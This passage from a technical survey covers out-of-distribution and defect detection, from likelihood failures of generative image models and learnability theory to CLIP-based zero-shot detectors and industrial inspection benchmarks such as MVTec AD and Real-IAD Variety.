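An image model can assign higher density to out-of-distribution images than to images like those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

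| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model gave house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than the objects it was trained on. Two other kinds of generative model made the same error. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

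In a simplified version of the model, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. If a model has learned a bell curve with variance 1 in every dimension, new data with the same centre but a variance of 0.25 will lie closer to the peak and get a higher average density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a general tendency to give higher likelihoods to "simpler" data.

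Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet was fairly good at detecting iNaturalist images as out-of-distribution but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately, even though it had not been trained on them.

### Typical sets and likelihood ratios

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be one that samples almost never come near. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has density proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which is highest at the origin. But the squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so when d is large, a random sample usually has a length close to √d.

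For d = 3,072, that length is about 55.4, and nearly all samples have lengths between 53 and 58. The density at the origin is about e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a typical sample, so a detector that flags low densities would assign the origin the lowest anomaly score. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because there is so little volume there.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether inputs lie in the typical set, the region where samples normally fall. For a single input, the idea amounts to flagging x if

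|−log p(x) − Ĥ| > ε

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over ordinary data and ε is a tolerance. The house numbers would then be suspicious because their density is too high. The paper reported that its test detected the OOD data in several of the cases that had defeated plain likelihood.

An unfamiliar input can still have an ordinary likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the point (1, 1, …, 1) has the typical length, √d, so it passes the length test. But the average of its coordinates is 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected 0. The origin fails the length test but passes one based on the average. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality depends on which property one examines.

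A likelihood ratio instead compares two models:

S(x) = log p_bg(x) − log p_in(x)

A likelihood-ratio score divides an input's density under the in-distribution model by its density under a background model, p_bg, which describes a broader range of data. If an image's simplicity raises both densities by the same factor, the score doesn't change. Nor does it change under a change of coordinates. The relative Mahalanobis distance is one such ratio, with the whole training set as the background. If p_bg were the true OOD distribution, no score could rank inputs better, but in practice p_bg is a guess about what the outliers will look like.

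### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could succeed without seeing OOD data. Let D be a pairing of an ID distribution with an OOD distribution, and let 𝒟 be the set of pairings that might occur. The algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled ID examples and selects a detector from a set H. The risk R_D(h) is the expected loss of detector h from mistakes on both kinds of data. Detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

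E_S[R_D(A(S)) − inf_{h∈H} R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0, for every D in 𝒟

Its average risk must approach that of the best detector in H as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pairing.

Fang and colleagues derived a necessary condition. If a share α of the inputs is OOD, the risk is R^α = (1 − α)R^in + αR^out, and learnability requires

inf R^α = (1 − α) inf R^in + α inf R^out

for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The algorithm sees neither α nor any OOD data, so its average risk is a straight line in α. It can match the best possible risk everywhere only if that is a straight line too.

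This fails when ID and OOD data overlap. Suppose ID data are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD data from 1 to 3. Accepting everything makes R^in zero, and flagging everything makes R^out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But no detector can avoid mistakes between 1 and 2, and the best possible risk is min(α, 1 − α)/2, or 25% when both kinds are equally common. Detection is therefore not learnable if 𝒟 contains every possible pairing, except in trivial cases.

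Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. For the neural-network detectors that Fang and colleagues studied, it is learnable with a suitable architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images even at CIFAR's small size, so the theorem does not guarantee successful learning from training sets of realistic size.

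The positive results require more knowledge about the data. If only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest risk on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues also showed that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, where "far" means a gap of more than some τ > 0:

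dist(supp D_out, supp D_in) > τ

A distribution's support (supp) is the region where it can produce data. Near-OOD data may overlap with ID data, and the paper does not resolve when such data can be detected.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from that paper about when learning is possible. They also found that OOD detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker definition, which lets the algorithm keep drawing in-distribution examples until it has enough, rather than fixing the sample size in advance for all distributions.

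| Assumption about the data | Sample size fixed in advance | Sample size may vary |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap larger than a known τ | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size | Learnable |
| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size | Learnable |

When the gap is known, an algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms disappear as the sample grows. A smooth density works almost as well because it cannot jump from zero, so there is little data near the border. This allows some near-OOD detection, though nobody knows whether real images satisfy the assumption.

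### How far the objections reach

Learnability is a worst-case guarantee, and a score can rank inputs usefully without one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties. This is a good reply to the impossibility theorems, and to the complaint that a score measures only something correlated with being OOD. It does not help with the dogs, because their features contained almost no information to rank them by. Ranking is not exempt from the theorems either, since Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

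An operator can also restrict which outliers the detector has to catch. A factory might know that its main problems are a blocked lens and products from the neighbouring line. This restriction can satisfy the conditions of the theorems, and with examples of these outliers the operator can choose the right feature directions. But the operator has to know the outliers beforehand, so the method does not meet the 2021 research agenda's goal of detecting new forms of misuse.

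Broader pretraining is meant to address missing distinctions, and Li and colleagues accept that it generally helps. EVA02-L came within four points of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, closer than their oracle did using features from the largest DINOv2. The "irreducible" error was therefore a limit of one network's features, although EVA02-L had an advantage because it was pretrained on the collection that the ImageNet-OOD images came from.

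Pretraining cannot determine which distinctions matter for a given task. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that captures every breed gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than it gives a typical cat. That difference is irrelevant to an operator who wants to detect other animals, and a model that represented only "cat" and "dog" would work better.

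## Zero-shot detection with vision-language models

A vision-language model lets an operator state in words which distinctions matter. To build a detector for animals other than cats and dogs, the operator can write "cat" and "dog" without collecting photographs of either. Researchers call this zero-shot detection because it uses no training examples from the task.

### From class names to a score

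CLIP, the model behind most of this work, has an image encoder that turns a photograph into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Its developers trained both encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers its similarity to the texts of other images. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

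After this training, a photograph of a cat lies close to the sentence "a photo of a cat". An operator can therefore make a classifier by putting each class name into the template "a photo of a …" and finding the sentence most similar to a new image. Ming and colleagues turned this classifier into a detector in 2022 with a score called maximum concept matching (MCM). Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, write it as

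MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sᵢ is the image's similarity to the i-th class sentence and τ is a temperature. A low value counts as unfamiliar. MCM is the maximum softmax probability of 2016 with text similarities in place of logits.

Here is the score for two images and three classes.

| Image | Similarities | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.9996 |
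| Unknown | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.337 | 0.665 |

Lowering the temperature widens the gap from 0.017 to 0.33. That alone does not improve detection, since a threshold can separate 0.354 from 0.337 just as well. But the temperature can also change how the images rank by score. At τ = 1 the score depends mainly on how far the top similarity exceeds the average, and at τ = 0.01 on how far it exceeds the next-highest similarities. Suppose a known husky has similarities of 0.30 to "husky", 0.29 to "malamute" and 0.10 to "teapot", while an unknown object has 0.22, 0.18 and 0.18. At τ = 1 the husky scores higher (0.356 against 0.342). At τ = 0.01 it scores 0.731 and the unknown object 0.965, so the detector would flag the husky as out-of-distribution before the unknown object.

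A low temperature can therefore worsen detection when many of the listed classes are similar, as in ImageNet. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that detection on ImageNet improved as τ rose to about 0.1 and then levelled off, although the score it used included extra prompts for unknown things.

Like other softmax scores, MCM ignores the overall level of the similarities. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared MCM with the largest raw similarity, which keeps the level. On four narrow collections (birds, cars, food and pets) tested against plants, scenes and textures, the average miss rate (the share of OOD images accepted as ID) was 5.8% for MCM and 1.6% for the raw similarity. On two small sets of ImageNet classes chosen to resemble each other, MCM did better, with 7.4% against 9.8%.

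### Adding names for unknown things

Fort and colleagues had already tried giving CLIP the names of possible outliers in 2021. The names become extra sentences, and the detector asks how well the best known class competes with all of them:

S(x) = exp(s_max/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), summed over K known classes and M outlier names

Here s_max is still the largest similarity to a known class. If the unknown image in the table shows a fox and has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a fox", its score at τ = 0.01 falls from 0.665 to 0.002. The known image has a similarity of 0.19 to the same prompt, and its score stays at 0.9996.

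However, the operator has to guess the names. ZOC (2022) uses a model to generate candidate names, which requires an auxiliary dataset. ZOC scaled badly. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared many detectors on a common far-OOD test, with ImageNet-1k as the known data and four unknown sets: iNaturalist plants, SUN scenes, Places scenes, and Textures. ZOC had an AUROC of 81.8% and a miss rate of 85.2%, much worse than plain MCM.

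CLIPN (2023) adds a second text encoder to CLIP, trained on a large external collection, for negative sentences such as "a photo of no cat". For each class, the detector compares how well the image matches the ordinary sentence and the negative one. The extra training is necessary because CLIP's own text encoder handles negation poorly. He, Zhao and colleagues also had to work around this weakness in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2026). Their method uses a language model to list features that distinguish similar classes and builds sentences such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". It then adjusts the encoded sentences using training images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, they report an AUROC 1.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points higher on Textures.

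NegLabel (2024) requires neither training nor guesses about the unknown classes. It takes thousands of WordNet terms outside the known label set and uses them all as negative labels. An image's score is the known labels' share of its total similarity to the known and negative labels. A successor, CSP, adds more negative labels.

Few-shot prompt learning keeps both encoders fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. These are trained on a few labelled images per class, often 16. LoCoOp applies this method to OOD detection. It had an AUROC of 93.5% and a miss rate of 28.6% on the far-OOD test.

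### Far-OOD gains and near-OOD losses

Zhu and colleagues built a harder test by treating a random 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as unknown. The next table shows their results alongside the far-OOD results from Li and colleagues. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the miss rate, both in percent.

| Method | ImageNet-1k against plants, scenes and textures | 400 ImageNet classes against the other 600 |
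|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.8 / 43.9 | 85.8 / 53.3 |
| CLIPN | 93.1 / 31.1 | 81.4 / 64.4 |
| NegLabel | 94.2 / 25.4 | 75.7 / 77.3 |
| CSP | 95.8 / 17.5 | 78.8 / 68.5 |

Every addition to MCM improved results on the far-OOD test and worsened them on the ImageNet split. Zhu and colleagues suggest that using negative labels means assuming unknown images look distinctive, an assumption that fails when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. They were promoting a rival method, which is reason for some caution about the comparison.

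Another near-OOD test points the other way. On a version of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets with all 1,000 ImageNet classes known, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 75.5% for NegLabel and only 59.9% for MCM. The number of known classes may explain part of the conflict, because a longer list gives an unknown image more chances to match something. Neither result is impressive, since the 2016 softmax score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 76.0% in OpenOOD v1.5. (The test sets differ slightly, because Li and colleagues also count ImageNet-O as near-OOD.)

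Li and colleagues developed SynOOD to improve near-OOD detection by training on synthetic images that resemble in-distribution ones. A multimodal language model lists everything in a photograph except its main subject, such as the bamboo, tourist and railing around a panda. An image generator then redraws the picture around those things, guided by an energy score from an ordinary classifier towards images that no longer count as in-distribution. The researchers used about 50,000 of these images to train a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder and adjust roughly half of some 11,000 negative labels.

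SynOOD was designed for near-OOD detection but improved far-OOD detection more. The near-OOD miss rate fell from 74.7% with NegLabel to 71.7%, while the far-OOD miss rate in the same benchmark fell from 25.7% to 17.1%. On the Places photographs, it fell from 35.6% to 12.1%. This last result is suspiciously good because Bitterwolf and colleagues found so many known objects in that set, and SynOOD must be flagging many of the pictures that contain them as OOD.

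The score that Zhu and colleagues propose, ΔEnergy, needs no extra labels and did best on their split of ImageNet, with an AUROC of 87.1% and a miss rate of 46.4%. It sets the image's largest similarity to zero and measures how much the energy changes. They stress that this widens the gap between known and unknown images, but as with temperature, a wider gap is worth little unless the order changes too. If p₁ is the MCM score, the change in energy at τ = 0.01 is almost exactly −log(1 − p₁), which ranks images as MCM does. The gain must therefore come from a further step, in which they repeat the calculation for the second-largest similarity and average the two:

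ΔEnergy ≈ −½ [log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂)]

ΔEnergy raises the score of an image that fits two known classes. Suppose an image of a husky has probabilities of 0.5 for "husky" and 0.5 for "malamute", and an image of an unknown object has 0.5 for one class and the rest spread over hundreds of others. MCM scores each image 0.5, but ΔEnergy scores the husky about 0.69 and the unknown object about 0.35.

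Tuned prompts did worse than untuned CLIP when the known classes appeared in unusual forms. Zhu and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell sketches, artistic renderings and other altered images of the known classes from images of unknown classes. LoCoOp, which tunes prompts, had an AUROC of 70.0%, compared with 75.7% for MCM on untuned CLIP. Learning from 16 ordinary photographs per class may have fit the prompts too closely to that style of image.

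### Language models that suggest outliers

A language model can supply outlier names suited to the known classes, where NegLabel draws them from a dictionary. A 2024 method, EOE, asks a text-only model to imagine such outliers. Xu and colleagues show a multimodal model pictures as well, in a method called MM-OOD. For near-OOD detection, they pick the most typical photograph of each known class and ask for things that look similar but belong to another domain. Their example answers for a husky are a gray wolf, a black stone and a red panda. CLIP then scores the image:

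S(x) = (highest probability of a known class) − 0.25 · (highest probability of an outlier name)

This requires photographs of the known classes, so it is less purely zero-shot than MCM. The results on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, the two sets of similar ImageNet classes, were as follows.

| Source of outlier names | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 98.50% | 7.39% |
| Text-only language model (EOE) | 98.65% | 6.69% |
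| Multimodal language model (MM-OOD) | 98.97% | 4.51% |
| True names of the unknown classes | 99.87% | 0.20% |

With only 10 or 20 known classes, all the AUROCs are far higher than on the other near-OOD tests. The last row shows that CLIP can make nearly all these distinctions when it is given the names of the unknown classes. The language model's guesses at those names provide less than half of that benefit.

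For far-OOD detection, Xu and colleagues found that showing the model a known image kept its suggestions too close to that image. They therefore ask the model for outlier names from text alone, generate a picture of one, and show the model that picture when asking for the final names. On ImageNet-1k, the best setting had a miss rate of 57.3%, a point lower than EOE's but well above the 43.9% that Li and colleagues report for plain MCM on the same four unknown sets. The operator must also choose between the near and far procedures without knowing which kind of outlier will appear, so Xu and colleagues suggest mixing the two sets of names equally.

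In this design, the language model only proposes names, and CLIP determines whether the image is out-of-distribution. The construction of Fi-ImageNet-1k similarly used a language model only for descriptions and left the decisions to people. A multimodal model could instead examine the image and answer whether it shows any listed class. It would also have to give a confidence score that ranks images well, because a yes-or-no answer alone would leave the operator no threshold to adjust.

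### Where the advantage comes from

Lee and colleagues attribute CLIP's success to three properties of its shared image-text space. A known image is usually most similar to the sentence for its own class. An unknown image's highest similarity to any known-class sentence is lower than a known image's. Adding sentences for unknown things separates known and unknown images further, because unknown images tend to match those sentences relatively well.

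To measure the advantage, they compared CLIP, using both known and unknown prompts, with standard scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k. On the four far-OOD sets, the average miss rate was 32.9% for a CLIP transformer and 52.6% for the best image-only detector. The benefit was largest on scenes, with CLIP missing 29.8% on Places and the best image-only detector missing 61.5%. There was no benefit on Textures, where CLIP missed 47.4% and ODIN on a ResNet-50 missed 47.0%.

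This supports the idea that text helps with new kinds of content more than with new patterns, but it does not prove that text is the cause. CLIP was also trained on hundreds of millions of images, compared with 1.28 million for the classifiers, and the image-only detectors were fairly weak. ReAct, which uses no text, has a miss rate of 31.4% on the same four sets in Li and colleagues' comparison, slightly lower than the CLIP transformer's.

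The choice of vision-language model also affects which out-of-distribution images go undetected. ALIGN, a similar model from Google, missed only 4.6% of the iNaturalist plants but 60.7% of the textures. A larger CLIP lowered the average miss rate to 30.3% but did slightly worse on textures than the smaller one.

### Image noise and the wording of prompts

Lee and colleagues added noise and blur to the test images at increasing strengths. The AUROC stayed nearly level for most kinds of corruption but fell more clearly for "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. However, they altered the known and unknown images alike, so a detector that gave every noisy image a higher OOD score could still rank the two groups correctly. In deployment, that detector would flag grainy pictures of known objects as OOD.

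Zhu and colleagues' test with altered images comes closer to that situation, because only the known images changed in style. MCM's AUROC fell from 85.8% to 75.7%, and its miss rate rose from 53.3% to 70.3%. So CLIP's resistance to noise does not extend to every change in appearance.

Lee and colleagues found that rewording the known-class prompts could affect detection even when the intended meaning stayed the same. They tried synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, and detection tended to get worse the further the encoded prompts moved from the originals. The correlation was −0.42, so distance explained only about 18% of the variation, too little to predict reliably which wording would do harm. Among unknown-class prompts, moderately long ones worked best for iNaturalist, while longer ones could make detection of textures worse.

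Detection failed most clearly when the prompts were too broad. When the known classes were pet breeds, Lee and colleagues added "a photo of a pet" to the prompts for unknown things, and detection became much worse. The same happened with food, birds and dogs. Known images also match the broad label, which lowers their scores. For example, if a known image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own class and 0.29 to a broad negative label, its score at τ = 0.01 drops from 0.9996 to about 0.73. Anyone who takes negative labels from a dictionary therefore has to remove such broad terms, along with synonyms of the known classes.

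Lee and colleagues also describe these detectors as vulnerable to manipulated text. Their evidence covers the length and vocabulary of prompts, but not typing errors or deliberate attacks. In most deployments the operator writes the prompts and an outsider controls only the image, so the more practical difficulty is choosing a wording without examples of the unknown images to test it on.

### When the dictionary contains the answer

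NegLabel missed only 1.9% of the iNaturalist plants, but 43.6% of the textures. Its negative labels come from WordNet, which contains many plant names, so they may well name many of the plants in the iNaturalist test. That could help a lot. On ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, using the true names of the out-of-distribution classes reduced the miss rate from 7.4% to 0.2%. CLIP's broad training data probably also included captioned photographs of most of these plants, which would add to the advantage.

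As with broad pretraining, this is harmless for an operator who only wants to reject whatever falls outside the declared label set. The operator of a bird classifier can load the researchers' dictionary, and if it includes every common household object, the classifier will reject them more reliably.

The reply justifies using the dictionary, but not treating the benchmark as a good guide to things the dictionary lacks. A product launched after CLIP was trained has no WordNet entry and no captioned photographs in the training data. The detector can flag it only if it matches the known classes poorly or happens to resemble a negative label. Researchers could estimate the difference by removing the test classes' names and synonyms from the negative labels and repeating the test.

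The declared label set can also be too coarse for the operator's purpose. A cracked bottle is still a bottle, so a detector that uses only object names has no basis for rejecting it.

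## Defect detection in industrial inspection

Industrial defect detectors usually learn only from images of normal products, then must decide whether a new product is defective and mark the defective pixels. Normal images are plentiful because factories typically make more than 99% of their products without defects, according to *Real-IAD Variety* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Images of defects, such as cracks in a bottle, are scarce, and nobody can list every defect that might occur.

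Much of the research uses MVTec AD, a dataset that MVTec Software published in 2019. According to *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023), it has 5,354 images in 15 categories, including bottles, screws, pills, leather and carpet. The 3,629 training images are all free of defects, while 1,258 of the 1,725 test images show one, a far higher share than on a production line. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) reports 73 types of defect, with each defective area outlined to the pixel.

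Scratches, dents and contamination are structural defects. A missing or misplaced part is a logical defect, because each piece of the image may look normal even though the arrangement is wrong. A separate dataset, MVTec LOCO AD, tests detection of both kinds.

Image-level scores measure whether a detector flags the right products, and pixel-level scores measure whether it marks the right places. Pixel-level AUROC makes detectors look better than they are because nearly all pixels are normal. Suppose a defect covers 1% of a 256 × 256-pixel image, and a detector marks 90% of the defective pixels and 5% of the others. It then marks about 590 defective pixels and 3,240 normal ones, so only 15% of the marked pixels are defective. Yet the AUROC is about 98% if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of this 15% and the 90% caught, is 26%. Papers often report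 F1 at the threshold that maximizes it on the test images, which an operator could not know in advance.

### PatchCore

PatchCore (2022) applies the nearest-neighbour idea to small patches of an image. It passes each normal training image through a pretrained network and keeps the features from two middle layers, which form a grid with one feature vector per patch. A 256 × 256 pixel image gives a 32 × 32 grid, so 200 normal images produce 204,800 vectors. PatchCore keeps a representative subset of these vectors, called the memory bank M.

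For each patch p of a new image, it finds the distance to the closest stored patch:

s(p) = min ‖p − m‖, over all m in M

These distances form a map of suspicious places. The image's own score is essentially the largest of them:

S(x) = max s(p), over all patches p

The maximum matters because defects are small. Suppose ten of the 1,024 patches show a crack and lie at a distance of 6, while the others average 1.5 and never exceed 2. The crack raises the average distance by only 0.04, but it raises the maximum from 2 to 6. A speck of dust on a good bottle can also raise the maximum, which is one source of false rejects.

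PatchCore has more trouble with a missing screw, because the exposed metal may closely match bare metal elsewhere on a normal product, and then no patch looks abnormal. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025) makes the general point that a detector can find a structural defect by spotting abnormal features, but to find a logical defect it often has to notice that normal features are absent.

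### WinCLIP

WinCLIP (2023) uses words in place of the memory bank. It puts the product's name into phrases for a normal and a damaged state, such as "flawless bottle" and "damaged bottle", and CLIP measures how well each phrase matches the image. To find the defect, WinCLIP repeats the comparison for many small overlapping windows. If a window has similarity s_n to the normal phrases and s_d to the damaged ones, its anomaly score is

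exp(s_d/τ) / (exp(s_n/τ) + exp(s_d/τ))

With similarities of 0.24 and 0.26 and a temperature τ of 0.01, the score is 0.88. WinCLIP combines the scores of overlapping windows into a map.

On MVTec AD, WinCLIP detected defective products better using only text than PatchCore did using up to four normal images. *AnomalyVFM* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2026) reports an image-level AUROC of 91.8% for WinCLIP without any images of the product, compared with 83.4% for PatchCore with one normal image and 88.8% with four. With a bank built from a single bottle, PatchCore has little basis for telling a crack from the harmless differences between bottles. WinCLIP+, which uses both text and normal images, reached 93.1% with one image and 95.2% with four.

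Normal images helped more with locating the defect. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) ran these detectors on MVTec AD and calculated a pixel-level AUROC for each defective image. The average was 87.5% for WinCLIP with no normal images, 96.3% for WinCLIP+ with one and 97.8% for PatchCore with sixteen.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

A claim that a detector needs no training data can mean that it was given no images of the product, or only a few normal ones. It can also mean that the detector was trained on defects from other products but not from this one.

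| System | Images of this product | Real defects on other products |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Normal images, from one to hundreds | None |
| AnomalyDINO | A few normal images | None |
| WinCLIP | None | None |
| AnomalyCLIP | None | Yes |
| AdaptCLIP | None, or a few normal images | Yes |
| AnomalyVFM | None, or a few normal images | None, but many generated ones |

AnomalyDINO is a patch-based detector like PatchCore, but it takes its features from DINOv2 and is meant for cases with only a few normal images. AnomalyCLIP replaces WinCLIP's handwritten phrases for "normal" and "abnormal" with trainable ones that do not depend on the product.

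Those phrases need examples to train on. As Fučka and colleagues explain, recent zero-shot detectors train on the test set of VisA, a collection of 12 other products, before being tested on MVTec AD. For tests on other datasets, they train on MVTec AD's test set. *ADSeeker* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same procedure with an inspection system built around a multimodal language model. The procedure is realistic for a manufacturer with a new product, who can use the same public data. But the detector has already trained on hundreds of labelled scratches and holes, so its score does not show how well CLIP detects damage without this training.

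AnomalyVFM uses generated images of defects instead of real ones. An image generator creates a picture of an object, such as a metal part on a plain background, then redraws a rectangular area of the object to match a description such as "cracked". The generator often fails to add the defect, so the method compares DINOv2 features of the two pictures and discards pairs that differ too little. It outlines the defect using the places where the features differ. Without this filtering, image-level AUROC fell by 3.8 points and pixel-level AUROC by 14.6.

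Fučka and colleagues then trained a large vision model on 10,000 generated images, adding small adjustable layers throughout the network. Averaged over nine industrial datasets, its image-level AUROC was 94.1%, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from the added layers, since the same model reached 93.0% with them and ordinary training data. The generated images allow the method to work without real defects and without losing accuracy. Finding the exact defective pixels remained difficult. The pixel-level AUROC was 96.9%, but the best F1 was only 44.3%.

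### Harder products

MVTec AD no longer separates the leading methods. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leading methods' scores on MVTec AD and VisA often differed by less than one percentage point in AU-PRO, which averages how much of each defective region a detector covers while it marks few normal pixels. In response, the paper introduced MVTec AD 2, which adds eight products with transparent or overlapping objects, very small defects and large variation among normal items. Leading methods averaged below 60% AU-PRO on it. The test images also vary in lighting, and MVTec keeps the answers to part of the test secret so that researchers cannot tune their detectors on them.

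Real-IAD Variety tests breadth with 198,950 images of 160 products from 28 industries. Because real defects were rare, a team of 12 spent 11,000 hours preparing the materials and adding defects to them by hand.

The table gives the image-level AUROC followed by the best pixel-level F1, both in percent. The WinCLIP figures come from Lee's own run, which scored slightly below the published result on MVTec AD. Clef-flash is a multimodal model that takes a question about an image and returns a probability.

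| Detector, with no images of the product | MVTec AD | Harder dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyCLIP | 91.6 / 39.1 | 69.3 / 39.6 (Real-IAD Variety) |
| AdaCLIP, another detector with trained prompts | 89.2 / 43.4 | 71.1 / 36.8 (Real-IAD Variety) |
| WinCLIP | 90.3 / not given | 54.8 / not given (MVTec AD 2) |
| Clef-flash | 92.4 / not given | 66.8 / not given (MVTec AD 2) |

AnomalyCLIP's image-level score fell by 22 points, while its pixel-level F1 barely changed. F1 depends on how common defective pixels are, so pixel-level figures from two datasets are not strictly comparable. The image-level labels may also account for some of the fall. Wang and colleagues photographed each part from five angles and labeled all five images of a defective part as anomalous. Some defects are invisible from some angles, and a detector given only one of those images cannot identify the part as defective.

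Image-level F1 is nearly useless on this dataset because about eight in nine test images are anomalous, so flagging every image would give an F1 of about 94%. SimpleNet, a detector trained with artificial noise, had an F1 of 93.0% but an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A manufacturer with many products might prefer a single detector for all of them. Wang and colleagues trained such detectors on 30 products and then on all 160. SimpleNet's AUROC fell from 75.4% to 53.7%, but Dinomaly, which uses DINOv2 features, fell only from 91.4% to 85.4%. The paper's summary reports a drop of 10% to 20% for leading methods, which overstates the drop for the best of them.

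A few photographs of defect-free products recovered much of the loss. Across the 160 products, AdaptCLIP's image-level AUROC rose from 72.9% with no images of the product to 88.1% with four defect-free examples, and its pixel-level F1 rose from 39.9% to 52.9%. A factory can easily photograph four good parts, so the strict zero-shot setting matters less in inspection than its prominence in research suggests.

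### From papers to factories

Baitieva and colleagues at Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo retested eight detectors on eight datasets, five with defects from real production and three with defects made in a laboratory. They trained each detector separately for each product, using normal images.

One measure used in industry is the share of good parts that a detector clears when its threshold lets through 2% of the defective ones, which shows how much work it saves human inspectors. On VAD, a set of 5,000 images of one product with more than 20 types of real defect, PatchCore had the best AUROC, 88.0%, but cleared only 16.5% of the good parts, and no detector tested cleared more than 28%. If 1% of 10,000 parts were defective, PatchCore would clear about 1,630 good parts and miss two defective ones, leaving about 8,360 parts for people to inspect.

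On BTAD, another dataset with real defects, PatchCore cleared 67.3% of good parts, though its AUROC of 95.5% was only 7.5 points higher than on VAD. AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order. On VAD, RD4AD had a lower AUROC than PatchCore (84.7% against 88.0%) but cleared more good parts (20.1%).

A 2% miss rate is strict. Baitieva and colleagues cite evidence that human inspectors miss up to 25% of some types of defect. A factory that only wanted to match its inspectors could set a looser threshold and pass more parts, though the acceptable miss rate depends on how much a defect would harm the customer.

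High scores on MVTec AD predicted these results poorly. GLASS, which trains on artificial defects, had reached 99.9% on MVTec AD, but on VAD it had an AUROC of 79.2% and cleared 10.3% of good parts, well behind the older PatchCore. On real images of pills, however, GLASS was the best of the eight methods. Logical defects were hard for every method, and none cleared more than 30.4% of good parts on MVTec LOCO AD.

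Researchers' testing methods raised some published scores. Some researchers train a detector for many rounds and report the round that did best on the test images. Others crop the edges of every image, which removes false alarms there but would also hide a defect near the edge. Baitieva and colleagues did neither. To see how much the stopping point matters, they set aside some of VAD's training images, including defective ones, and used them to decide when to stop training. SimpleNet's AUROC rose from 68.4% to 82.5%, and its training stopped after 12 rounds instead of 160. A factory without defective images could not choose a stopping point this way.

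They also varied the conditions of training and use:

- Doubling the image width from 256 to 512 pixels raised the average share of good parts that PatchCore cleared from 40.9% to 60.0% on three datasets. It lowered RD4AD's share from 44.7% to 41.3%. The poor VAD results, measured at 256 pixels, may therefore understate what PatchCore could do there.
- When defective images replaced 16% of the supposedly normal training images, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 89.2% to 84.7% and SimpleNet's from 80.4% to 68.8%. Simulated changes in the camera images did more damage, taking PatchCore from 91.6% to 74.4% in a separate test.
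- Training on 1,000 real defects helped surprisingly little on VAD. The better of two supervised detectors had an AUROC of 89.0%, one point above PatchCore. Both designs date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones might use the examples better.

These experiments used recorded images, so they show how detectors handle real parts, but not how many defects a running inspection station lets through or how its staff respond to false rejects.

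### Setting a threshold without defects

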